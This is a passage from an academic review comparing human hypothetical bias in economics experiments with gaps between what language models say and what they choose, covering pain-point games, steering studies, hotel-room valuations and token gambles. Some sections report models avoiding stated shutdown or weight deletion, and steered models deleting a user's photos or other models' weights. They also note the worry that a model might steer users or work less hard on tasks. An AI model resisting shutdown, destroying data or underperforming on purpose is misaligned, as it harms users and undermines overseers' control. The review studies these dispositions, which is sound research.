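Wang and colleagues use "revealed preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a model that reliably swerves has such a disposition. Their objection to Gu and colleagues' scenarios therefore depends on a further requirement, which they share with economists, that the chooser face the consequences.

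### What a reward has to do

In 1982 the economist Vernon Smith set out conditions a reward must meet for researchers to control people's choices with it. People must always prefer more of the reward to less. The amount they get must depend on what they choose, and they must understand how. The reward must also outweigh their other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please the researcher. Cash usually meets all three conditions, which is why economists trust the answers of the group that pays.

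It is much less clear that points do the same for a model. In the game in Keeling and colleagues' *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. When the game involved only points, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs. But the prompt had told them that their goal was to maximise points, so the result shows that they follow instructions, not that they prefer more points. People want money without being told to.

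The second condition holds only within the scenario the prompt describes, where the points depend on the choice. In fact, the points buy nothing, and the exchange ends with the model's answer, so the model never reaches a later stage at which it could spend the points or feel the pain.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because models have strong competing tendencies from training. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 14% of runs when the prompt threatened "very intense" pain and in more than three quarters when the pain was "extremely intense". It refused in fewer than one run in ten when the pain was "excruciating", which is presumably worse. In one reply it said it would not encourage acts involving pain "even hypothetically". Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains such behaviour. If so, a model that gives up a point to avoid pain may be following a rule against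 endorsing harm rather than weighing the described pain against the point.

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves applied similar reasoning to surveys in 2007. If respondents don't believe a survey is consequential, or don't care about the outcome, every answer leaves them equally well off, so economic theory doesn't predict what they will say. When a model answers two inconsequential questions, the theory gives no reason to expect the answers to agree or to treat either one as the model's true preference. Neither answer can then serve as the trustworthy figure that a calibration factor divides by.

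### Points against described pain

Keeling and colleagues borrowed their design from research on animals. A lizard may put up with the cold to reach tastier food, and biologists treat such trade-offs as some evidence that the animal feels discomfort. The lizard actually gets cold, whereas Keeling and colleagues gave the models a sentence stating that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". They rated the pain from 1 to 10 in half of the experiment and labelled it from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in the other half. In a second experiment, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. They ran every version 50 times on each model.

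Four of the nine models made at least one clear trade-off, in which most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure passed some level. Cohere's Command R+ did so on both scales for both pain and pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded most sharply to the pain ratings. The researchers estimate that if a model takes the third point in 50% of runs at some level of pain, one step up the scale would cut that share to about 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17% for GPT-4o and 47% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain and mostly ignored pleasure.

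Some of the other results are hard to explain if the models were weighing costs. Llama 3.1 8B often picked 1, even though 2 brings more points and no more pain. Command R+ treated "extremely mild" pleasure as more attractive than "mild" pleasure. The models may have been reacting partly to the word "extremely".

Keeling and colleagues think that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but a model could use such a representation to imitate a sensible human player without minding the pain. The study also had no human participants, so it provides no measure of hypothetical bias in people to compare with the models' gap. To measure that bias, an economist would need to run the study with one group of people who only imagined the pain and another who felt it.

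Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, later gave the game to Google's Gemma 2 9B and examined the model's internal activity as it played. The model almost always avoided the pain, however mild. From its earliest layers, they could perfectly separate prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a method that only counted words recovered much of the same signal. They found stronger evidence by pushing the model's internal activity towards pleasure or pain, which changed how much it favoured 2 over 3.

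So the described pain influences the choice. But a model playing a text adventure would also avoid a door with a dragon behind it, and researchers could presumably find a representation of the dragon in its internal activity. Bianco and Shiller's result shows that the model uses the description when it chooses, which is weaker than showing that the model loses anything by choosing.

### Shutdown, deletion and free time

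Pain may be the wrong threat for something without a body. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck's *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with five things that could plausibly happen to a model: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown, and a chance of deletion of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. Each outcome ranged from 0 to 10, where 0 meant it would not happen. They tested eight models on all six versions, 50 times at each level.

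In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, the size of the threat or reward significantly affected the choice, in the statistical sense. The researchers count only five combinations as showing coherent preferences and 26 as showing no trade-off. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the third point as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the chance reached 50%.

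In a game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a stated 40% chance of deletion for one extra point. Perhaps it doesn't mind deletion, or perhaps it didn't take the threat seriously. The experiment can't show which, and the same problem arises whenever a penalty is only stipulated. If someone took a 40% risk of losing her house to win a penny, an economist would first ask whether she thought the bet was real.

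The criterion behind the count of five is also too strict a measure of coherence. To qualify, a model's choices had to move in one direction across all eleven levels. With 50 runs per level, chance alone will often produce a reversal. By a rough calculation, a model whose true share of 3s fell by 10 percentage points at every level would show at least one reversal more than half the time. GPT-4o's response to restricted capabilities ranged over 90 percentage points, but the researchers classed it as weak. The results therefore show more sensitivity to described threats than the count suggests.

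Mikaelson and colleagues also considered that models might avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points. They tested this by rerunning the game with a sentence saying it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, which counts against the idea. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer significant, which the researchers read as partial support. However, the estimated effect shrank only from -0.20 to -0.16, and the rerun used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so even an unchanged effect could easily have missed significance. The final round was also just as imaginary as the shutdown, so the test shows how models respond to an added sentence in the story.

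The first limitation the researchers list is that they could not deliver the outcomes. Only the companies that run commercial models could give them free time or take away their hardware. The prompt also describes shutdown as turning off all the infrastructure that hosts the model. To believe this, a model would have to think that a one-digit answer could switch off a service many other people were using.

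### Changing the model's state instead of describing it

Some researchers have tried to get around the problem with activation steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers directly to a model's internal activity while it processes text. The pattern might be the average difference between the model's activity on text about distress and its activity on text about contentment.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, argue that existing designs, including Keeling and colleagues', often lack an emotionally neutral comparison or a cost for acting, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is seeking relief. They steered Qwen 2.5 models with a pattern extracted from sentences about pain and offered them two buttons. Without steering, the models chose a button described as deleting the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in at most 5% of trials. With steering,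 they chose it in 51% to 94%, even when they were offered nothing in return. A model trying to escape pain would have no reason to press a harmful button that offered no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering mostly disrupts the model's avoidance of harm.

In a re-test reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the order of the buttons had a large effect. In one version, steered models deleted the user's photographs in 92.1% of trials when the prompt described the relief button first and in 15.8% when it came second. But part of the original result held up. When the alternative was harmless, a pain pattern led the larger model to delete the photographs in 83.4% of trials, compared with 15.8% for a sadness pattern. Something specific to pain does affect the choice, but the model doesn't seem to weigh it against other things.

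Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closer to the design economists would want. A model wrote several short passages about being in each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While it wrote about one of them, the researchers steered it towards a good or bad state. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Because steering could change the passages, they ran another version in which the text was identical in every condition and only the stored traces of the model's earlier processing differed. In five of seven models, these traces reliably shifted the choice towards the zone with the better state.

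Here the bad state existed outside the prompt, as a measurable change in the model's processing. But it is doubtful that the model chose based on its own experience. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and steering also changed the model's predictions about what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model treats the state as a property of the zone, which is more like hearing that a restaurant is bad than having eaten there. The choice also had no consequences, since the researchers measured it from the probabilities the model gave to the two names.

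In another of their experiments, the choice did have consequences, because one model, OLMo 2 32B, was given tools to steer itself. It regularly removed the bad state, more often when the dose was stronger and more often than it removed random patterns, but it did not tend to give itself the good state. This satisfies Smith's second condition, because what happens inside the model depends on what it chooses. It is still unclear whether the bad state is a cost to the model. A model might remove it because it interferes with writing, much as a person might turn off a noisy fan without being in pain.

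### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of the comparison can reply that people also respond to what they believe the consequences will be, rather than to the consequences themselves. No mouse received a shock in Bostyn and colleagues' experiment, but the students chose differently from people who read a description, partly because the students thought a mouse might be shocked. Carson and Groves also define a consequential question by what the respondent believes. If belief is enough for people, a model that believed in a stipulated cost could be in the same position as the students.

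I find no fault with this reply in principle. Researchers can run a valid test without delivering a cost, so the argument from missing consequences is too strong if it means that no experiment with stipulated costs could measure hypothetical bias. But the reply does little to support the existing studies. A valid test would need two versions of the same choice, one that the model believed and one that it didn't. Keeling and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues each ran only one version, and neither group measured whether the models believed the threats, whereas Bostyn and colleagues measured belief in their students.

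Believing that a cost is real also isn't enough. A student who believes in the shock presumably dislikes the idea of hurting a mouse, but a model could believe that it would lose points and not care. A model might even regard every test question as consequential, since developers may use its answers to train later versions. Both of its answers would then have something at stake, so the contrast between hypothetical and real choices would again be missing.

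Another reply is that a stipulated cost still tests whether a model's words and choices agree. If a model says it likes philosophy best but avoids the philosophy room whenever another room pays more imaginary coins, its stated preference is a poor guide to its choices in the game. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* takes this approach, and argues that if separate measures of a preference agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several measures of what models find good or bad agree more closely as models get larger.

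This reply defends the experiments as tests of consistency, which is how most of the researchers use them, but it doesn't justify comparing them with hypothetical bias. People in a payment experiment can be perfectly consistent across two surveys and still overstate what they will pay. Agreement between a model's words and its choices is also weaker evidence than agreement between a person's words and her spending, because the model may draw both from the same patterns in its training text. The right human yardstick is a figure such as the correlation of 0.41 that Huang and colleagues found between people's questionnaire scores and their scenario choices.

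The last reply is that a deployed model's choices have real consequences for people, even if the model doesn't bear them. Gu and colleagues worry about medical, legal and financial uses, and about models that carry out long tasks in which people can't check every decision. Wang and colleagues point out that a model might steer users towards tasks it prefers, or work less hard on others.

This is a good reason to care about the gap, and it also weakens the claim that real consequences must fall on the chooser, since in the mouse experiment they would have fallen on the mice. But harm to a patient can influence a model's choice only if the model distinguishes a real patient from an imaginary one and gives the difference some weight. The scenario studies don't test this, because all of their patients and pedestrians are imaginary. To test it, researchers would have to compare a model's answer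 to a test question with its decision on the same case in a system where people act on its answer.

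## Whether the human and model gaps can be expressed in one unit

Even if researchers found a choice in which a model really gave something up, they would still have to measure the model's gap on a scale that also applies to people. The scales now in use mostly differ. Economists report calibration factors, and psychologists usually report correlations across people. Researchers who test models report correlations across values, rates of agreement between statements and choices, and divergences between sets of answers.

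### Ratios and correlations

Answers can be wrong in total and still rank people correctly, as when everyone gives a charity half of what they pledged. The reverse can also happen. Suppose five people would really pay between $2 and $10 for a jar of honey. The table gives two invented sets of their survey answers.

| Person | Really pays | Survey A: everyone doubles | Survey B: right average, scrambled order |
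|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| Ben | $4 | $8 | $2 |
| Cara | $6 | $12 | $6 |
| Dev | $8 | $16 | $10 |
| Eve | $10 | $20 | $4 |
| Average | $6 | $12 | $6 |

In survey A the calibration factor is 2 and the correlation is 1, so halving each answer gives exactly what that person pays. In survey B the factor is 1 and the correlation is 0, so a shopkeeper could use the answers to forecast total sales but not to guess who will buy at $7. Since either number can take any value while the other stays the same, we can't convert a factor of 2 or 3 into a correlation, or meaningfully compare a model's rank correlation of 0.3 with people's threefold overstatement.

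Economists occasionally report both a ratio and a correlation for the same data. Carson, Flores and colleagues (1995), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, the draft of their 1996 paper, compared 616 survey values with values derived mostly from behaviour such as travel. The mean ratio was 0.89 and the rank correlation was 0.78. Murphy and colleagues seem to have confused the two when they cited 0.89 as a correlation.

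Carson and colleagues also calculated the inverse ratio, behavioural value divided by survey value. Its mean was 5.67, because a few very small survey values produced very large ratios. The mean of the original ratio had put survey values 11% below behavioural values. A correlation does not have this problem, since it is the same whichever variable comes first.

The 0.78 is not directly comparable with the 0.2 to 0.7 agreement between Llama 3.1 405B's stated and chosen rankings in *Mind the Gap*. Carson and colleagues' goods range from a day's fishing to a house outside an earthquake zone near Los Angeles, and even a poor survey would put those in the right order. When they left out every comparison with a value above 500, the ordinary correlation fell from over 0.8 to 0.60, though the rank correlation fell only to 0.72. A list of 16 values like privacy and truthfulness, nearly all of which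 most people approve of, does not have such a wide range.

A less common human measure is the share of people who do what they said they would. Carson and colleagues describe a study in which 72% of people who said they would donate to reduce acid rain in New York's Adirondack mountains did so several weeks later. The share was 92% when the researchers stressed that they would have to pay. Almost as many people gave after saying no as failed to give after saying yes, so the number of donors was close to the number of pledges, although some donors had not pledged. In a Norwegian study, only 10% of those who said they would pay to join an environmental group joined when asked a month later. This measure suits a model that says it will do something and then does or doesn't, but it is of little use for a model that picks options in a described dilemma.

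### Correlations across people and across values

The correlations reported by Sheeran and by Huang and colleagues measure different things. Sheeran's 0.53 is a correlation across people, and means that those with stronger intentions to act are more likely to act. Huang and colleagues' figures, 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, are correlations across Schwartz's ten values, and measure whether the values that score high on the questionnaire are also the ones that respondents pick in the scenarios. If everybody in a town said that kindness matters more than wealth and chose accordingly, the correlation across values would be high. The correlation across people could still be zero if those who praise kindness most are no kinder than the rest.

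The 0.41 and 0.32 appear among correlations between average profiles. The average person and the average model had very similar questionnaire scores, with a correlation of 0.91, and almost identical scenario choices, with a correlation of 0.99. If the two groups have nearly the same scores and the same choices, the gap between scores and choices will also be nearly the same, so the closeness of 0.41 and 0.32 may reflect the test more than the respondents.

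Ten values are also very few for estimating a correlation. A standard way to show this comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who converted a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items. For r = 0.32, z is 0.33. With ten values the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the 95% interval is 0.33 ± 0.74. Converting the ends back to correlations gives about −0.39 to 0.79. For the human figure of 0.41, the interval is about −0.30 to 0.83.

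Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost completely. If the two correlations came from separate sets of values, researchers would need about 1,450 values in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.32 and 0.41, and Schwartz's theory has only ten. For the 16 values in *Mind the Gap*, the same method gives Llama an interval of roughly -0.33 to 0.63 when its correlation is 0.2, and 0.31 to 0.89 when it is 0.7. These intervals also overlap, so even the large improvement from letting the model answer "it depends" is less certain than the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 makes it look.

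These intervals are only illustrations. They treat the values as independent, but someone who prizes tradition will often prize conformity too, and a respondent who picks one option in a scenario cannot pick the other three. They also treat the ten values as a sample from a larger set, while Schwartz meant them to be roughly the whole set.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Noisy answers make a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists describe the size of this problem with a measure's reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two rounds of the same test. It runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly repeatable score. The usual correction, which goes back to Charles Spearman, is

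corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the scenario choices 0.6 (both invented), correcting for unreliability would raise people's observed correlation from 0.41 to 0.41/√(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.59. A model that answers almost identically each time might have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, so its correlation would rise only from 0.32 to 0.33. On these assumptions, the difference between people and models would grow from 0.09 to 0.26, with people more consistent.

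Huang and colleagues' repeat rate of 69.4% is the wrong input for this formula because it measures how often people gave the same answer to a single scenario. The researchers pooled dozens of scenarios to calculate how often each person chose each value, and that pooled frequency is much steadier. The correction may not apply to their 0.41 either. If that figure compares the averages of 47 people, as it seems to, most of the noise in individual answers has already cancelled out, and the true figure for the group is close to 0.41. Noise would matter much more for a correlation calculated separately for each person.

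The formula also gives erratic results. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that other kinds of error can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. This could easily happen with models, since a model that tends to pick the first option would look consistent across two tests that list the options in the same order.

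Researchers also can't take a typical reliability from the literature on people. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes experiments with about 1,500 people in which behavioural tests of risk-taking were consistently less reliable than questionnaires. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 579,114 people and found that the stability of risk measures varied a great deal, even among measures of the same kind. In Huang and colleagues' data on models, rewording the prompt moved the questionnaire scores by about 9% on average and the scenario choices by 2.5%, so models' questionnaire answers may be noisier than their choices.

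### One model asked many times

Researchers often put the same question to a model 50 or 100 times and report the share of answers that favour an option. That share describes a single respondent, even though it looks like the result of a survey of 100 people.

Gu and colleagues calculate both deviation and divergence from overall shares, such as the percentage of runs in which a model swerves a self-driving car. The same scores can be calculated for people, but they don't show whether the people or the model are more consistent. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 would always swerve, 50 never would, and all of them say so truthfully. Each person is consistent, yet a model that swerves in 50 runs out of 100 produces the same share with no settled answer. In Epley and Dunning's study, 90% of students said they would vote and 61% did, which gives a deviation of 0.29 and a divergence of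 about 0.29. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores are higher, at 0.36 and 0.42, but its shares count repeated answers from one system, while the students' shares count different people who each voted or did not.

The same confusion can arise over error bars. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as a longer wait or a longer walk, and estimated the sum at which each model would accept half the time. To get a margin of error, they drew 2,000 new samples from each model's own answers and recalculated the sum. That margin measures how precisely they estimated one model's price, whereas a margin in a survey of people mostly reflects how much prices vary from person to person. Prices did differ considerably between models, with Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepting modest sums and Claude and GPT-4o requiring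 much more.

Judging whether a model is unusual by human standards requires a separate figure for each person. The economists' meta-analyses don't provide this, because each calibration factor is an average over a whole experiment. Individuals usually vary more than averages do, so a model that overstated threefold might be extreme compared with the experiment averages but ordinary compared with the individual participants. Huang and colleagues already have the data for a better comparison. Each of their 47 participants has ten questionnaire scores and ten choice rates, so they could calculate 47 individual correlations and report where each model falls among them.

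### A price for a harbour view

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured models' choices in money and compared them with human figures for the same goods. They told models they were assistants making all of a user's decisions, and had them choose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, price per night and four other features, and each model faced 240 pairs.

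The models never stated a price, so the researchers inferred one from their choices. They assumed that each feature adds to a room's appeal and that a higher price reduces it, then found the weights that best fitted the choices. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to the appeal and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2 (invented numbers), the view is worth HK$300. Economists call this an implied willingness to pay.

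This worked for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed for four smaller models, some of which always chose the room listed first or seemed to prefer higher prices. The table averages two runs, one with the rooms in each order. The model figures are rounded to the nearest HK$10, and the last two rows are calculated from the unrounded values.

| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
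|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 350 | 240 | 250 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,700 | 1,410 | 790 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 226 | 420 | 260 | 160 |
| Ten floors higher | 220 | 180 | 70 | 110 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 1,270 | 380 | 160 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,430 | 730 | 420 |
| Total, as a multiple of the guests' total | 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation with the guests | 1 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.3 |

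Reusens and colleagues conclude that the models' values are generally higher than people's. This is true of Llama and GPT-4o overall, and of all three models for club access and refunds, but all three value the view at less than half of what guests do. Gemini's results follow almost exactly the same pattern as survey B. Its total matches the guests' total, but it values a refundable booking above a harbour view, whereas guests value the refund least. Gemini therefore looks human-like when judged by the ratio alone, but not by the correlation alone.

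The rank correlation also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. Reusens and colleagues price the floor one storey at a time, which makes it the lowest-priced feature for everybody. With that unit, the correlations rise to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, although no preference has changed.

### What the hotel guests really paid

The guests' values come from a 2015 study by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues, and they are hypothetical too. According to Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, interviewers asked 808 guests of a luxury hotel to choose between two imaginary rooms, six times each, and nobody paid for the room they picked. The ratio of 2.8 therefore compares two sets of stated preferences and is not a calibration factor. It shows that Llama's stated preferences for hotel rooms differ from those of guests in Hong Kong, but not that Llama overstates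 anything, because the comparison has no figure for what Llama would do if the payment were real.

The guests themselves may have overstated their values. The hotel charged HK$400 extra for a harbour view and more than half of the guests had booked one, which suggests the typical guest valued it at HK$400 or somewhat more. The estimate from the interviews was HK$771. This is only a weak hint of hypothetical bias, since some guests who paid HK$400 would have paid far more. The bookings are consistent with the interviews for the other two priced features. Fewer than a third of guests had taken club access at HK$980, and fewer than a quarter had taken a refundable rate at HK$960.

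Dividing the guests' values by 1.4 to 1.6 to correct for typical human overstatement would be a mistake. In choice experiments, people often overstate whether they would buy at all, and here the guests had to choose one of the two rooms.

The hotel's prices also suggest an explanation for some of the models' odd values. All three models price refunds and club access well above what guests said these were worth, and on the whole closer to what the hotel charged. The models may have learned what such things cost from text about hotels, which contains many prices and much less about what guests would be willing to pay. Reusens and colleagues did not test this.

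Their models' valuations also move far more easily than people's seem to. Cutting a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club reduced its value by almost half in all three models. Adding two sentences about beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Guests on business trips valued the club 25% more than guests on holiday. When the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club rose from about HK$850 to more than HK$92,000 a night.

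That last figure is less absurd than it looks. The implied value is a fraction with the weight of price on the bottom, so it grows without limit as that weight approaches zero, and an assistant whose user pays nothing has little reason to care about price. When the user was instead a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and the researchers could not estimate its values at all. A money unit therefore makes sense for a model only if the prompt gives it a reason to save money, whereas people already have one.

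Reusens and colleagues' method could still measure, in money, the gap between what a model says and what it chooses. Researchers could ask GPT-4o directly how much extra a user should pay for club access, and compare its answer with the HK$1,410 that its choices imply. The closest human counterpart would be experiments that ask people how much they would pay for something and also infer the amount from the same people's choices, with no real payment in either case.

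### Matching each result to a human number

A fair comparison of the human and model gaps needs the same kind of statistic for both, calculated over the same kind of thing, whether that is people, values or repeated answers. Few existing results on models meet this condition.

| Model result | Human number that can stand beside it |
|---|---|
| Correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices (Huang and colleagues) | 0.41, from people who took the same test |
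| Agreement between a stated ranking and choices in dilemmas (*Mind the Gap*) | None, until people rank the same values and face the same dilemmas |
| Correlation across models between self-description and human ratings (Contreras) | Agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them |
| Match rates across repeated runs of one model (Han and colleagues) | None; it would take one person answering many times |
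| Deviation or divergence between shares of answers (Gu and colleagues) | None; the published human shares count people |
| Ratio of ratings to bets (Bo and colleagues) | None; it only looks like a calibration factor |
| Money values implied by imagined choices (Reusens and colleagues) | Guests' stated values, as a comparison of tastes only |
| How often a model does what it said it would do | The share of people who follow through on a similar task |
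| Value with an imagined stake, divided by value with a real one | The median calibration factor, about 1.4 to 1.6 |

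## Whether models choose differently when a stake is described as real

Economists can make a stake real by paying participants, but researchers who test models can usually only write in the prompt that something is at stake and check whether the answers change. Real money affects some kinds of human choice and not others, which complicates using people's behaviour as a yardstick for such a change.

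### What real money does to people's choices

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points each time. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Most people switched later, giving up some average winnings for safety, which economists call risk aversion.

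Holt and Laury then multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, raising the top prize to as much as $346.50. People became far more cautious when the larger payoffs were real, but chose much as they had before when the payoffs were imaginary.

Harrison and colleagues (2005) criticized the design because everyone faced the large real payoffs only after the small real ones and the large imaginary ones, so the order of the tasks could have caused some of the extra caution. Holt and Laury accepted this and ran a new experiment in which each person saw only one kind of payoff. Larger payoffs still made people more cautious only when the money was real. With payoffs of a few dollars, it hardly mattered whether the money was real. Other economists have found smaller differences or none, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

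Patience, by contrast, seems not to depend on whether the payment is real. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as €10 today or €12 in a month. They randomly assigned people to real payment, imaginary payment or a one-in-ten chance of payment. Among 120 students in Seville, the paid and unpaid groups both chose to wait in an average of 5.6 of the ten choices between today and next month. The two groups also did not differ significantly in a study of 721 people in northern Nigeria.

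The Seville study was too small to rule out a difference of about one choice in ten. The Nigerian study was more precise, but 65% of participants always took the earlier money in the short-term choices. This left little room for participants to appear less patient, though exaggerated patience in an unpaid group would still have been detectable. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against extending their result to risk or generosity.

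Hypothetical bias in people is clearest for large, risky sums. By human standards, a model's patience and its attitude to a bet of a few dollars need not change when its stakes become real.

### The token game

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, published in November 2026, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities adapted this kind of experiment for nine models. In their token game, the gamble has equal chances of 20 tokens or none, and the sure number of tokens varies. They estimate a model's certainty equivalent by fitting a curve of the form

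ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bx,

where x is the sure number of tokens and P is the probability that the model takes it. The left side is zero when P is one half, meaning that the model is indifferent, so the certainty equivalent is −a/b.

The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a model that chooses only by average payoff will usually score 9.5 because the sure amounts go up one token at a time. If the model gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10, the curve puts the switch halfway between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50 in every version of the game.

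In the first phase, the tokens had no stated use, and the prompt varied only who would receive them. In the second, the prompt included a short explanation of what the final number of tokens would lead to. If the tokens belonged to the model or to another AI, more of them meant more GPU cores (the hardware that models run on) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. If they belonged to a person, each was worth $10. The researchers were not trying to convince the models that these consequences would really happen.

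The table shows how far, in tokens, each consequence moved the certainty equivalent from its value when tokens for the same recipient had no stated use. A minus sign means the model became more cautious. A dash means the shift was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Model | Own GPU cores | Own steering | Another AI's GPU cores | Another AI's steering | Money for a person |
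|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51 | −1.06 | −0.89 | −1.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – | – | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | −0.45 | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29 | −0.73 | – | −0.59 | +0.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | −0.27 | −0.24 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | −0.32 | – | – | – |
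| Qwen3-8B | – | unusable | unusable | unusable | −0.10 |

Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 remained significant after the correction, and in 18 of those the models' choices shifted towards the sure amount. Real money shifted people's choices in the same direction in Holt and Laury's experiments. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence.

The shifts are small, however. The median of the 20 is about a third of a token, or 3% of the gamble's average value. With a shift of this size, the model changed its answer some of the time at one or two of the sure amounts. Only two shifts are larger than one token, both from Opus 5. Qwen3-8B counts as the eighth responsive model because of a shift of 0.10 tokens whose margin of error includes zero. Llama became less willing to gamble, but it had slightly favored gambling before, so it ended up closer to neutral.

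For four models, who received the tokens mattered more than whether the tokens were worth money. Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious by 0.8 to 1.8 tokens when the tokens went to a person instead of to the model, even though nobody could spend them. Adding the $10 rate then changed each model's choices by at most 0.4 tokens, and it made Kimi less cautious.

The token game tests whether a model's choices depend on what the tokens are for. It compares tokens that have no use with tokens that have an imaginary use, so none of these shifts is hypothetical bias.

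### Calling the tokens real

The researchers came closer to the economists' comparison in a separate check of how easily small wording changes sway a model. They added one sentence from a list of 30 to the basic game. One says that the tokens are hypothetical, and another says that they are real and will be tallied across rounds. Others say that this is a throwaway round, that the exercise is part of an AI safety evaluation, or that it is a Tuesday.

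The researchers ran the check on four models. After they set aside the fifth of the versions that varied most, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were the same across the remaining sentences to within a hundredth of a token. Opus 5's differed by up to 0.9 tokens. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by its figures Opus 5 varied the most. These ranges don't isolate the effects of the "hypothetical" and "real" sentences, and the sentences with the largest effects may be among those set aside.

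Opus 5's range of 0.9 is also a reason for caution about the token game. The model's shifts of 0.5 to 1.2 tokens in that game are the largest in the table, but an irrelevant extra sentence may be able to move its choice by a similar amount. Some of the 30 sentences concern stakes, so part of the range may be a response to them. A fair test would compare the sentences about consequences with the ones about Tuesdays and igneous rocks, which the researchers included for this purpose.

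### From ten dollars to ten million

In another experiment, the researchers kept the money imaginary and raised the amounts, as Holt and Laury had done in their unpaid condition. The gamble paid either half or 1.5 times its average value, which rose from $10 to $10 million.

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout. The other four models for which the paper gives results grew more cautious as the sums rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 would accept about 5% less than the gamble's average payout to avoid it at $10, and about 15% less at $10 million. At the larger sum, they preferred a sure $8.5 million or so to an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from nothing to about 8%.

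The results for these four models are compatible with the behavior of either Holt and Laury's paid participants or their unpaid ones. Larger sums made the models more cautious, as they did the paid participants, even though the models' money was imaginary. But Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 90 at most, while these researchers multiplied them by a million. If the models' caution grows steadily with each tenfold increase, a ninetyfold increase would add only 3 to 5 percentage points, which an experiment with people could easily miss. People who imagine a bet of $10 million might also become cautious.

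### Described situations

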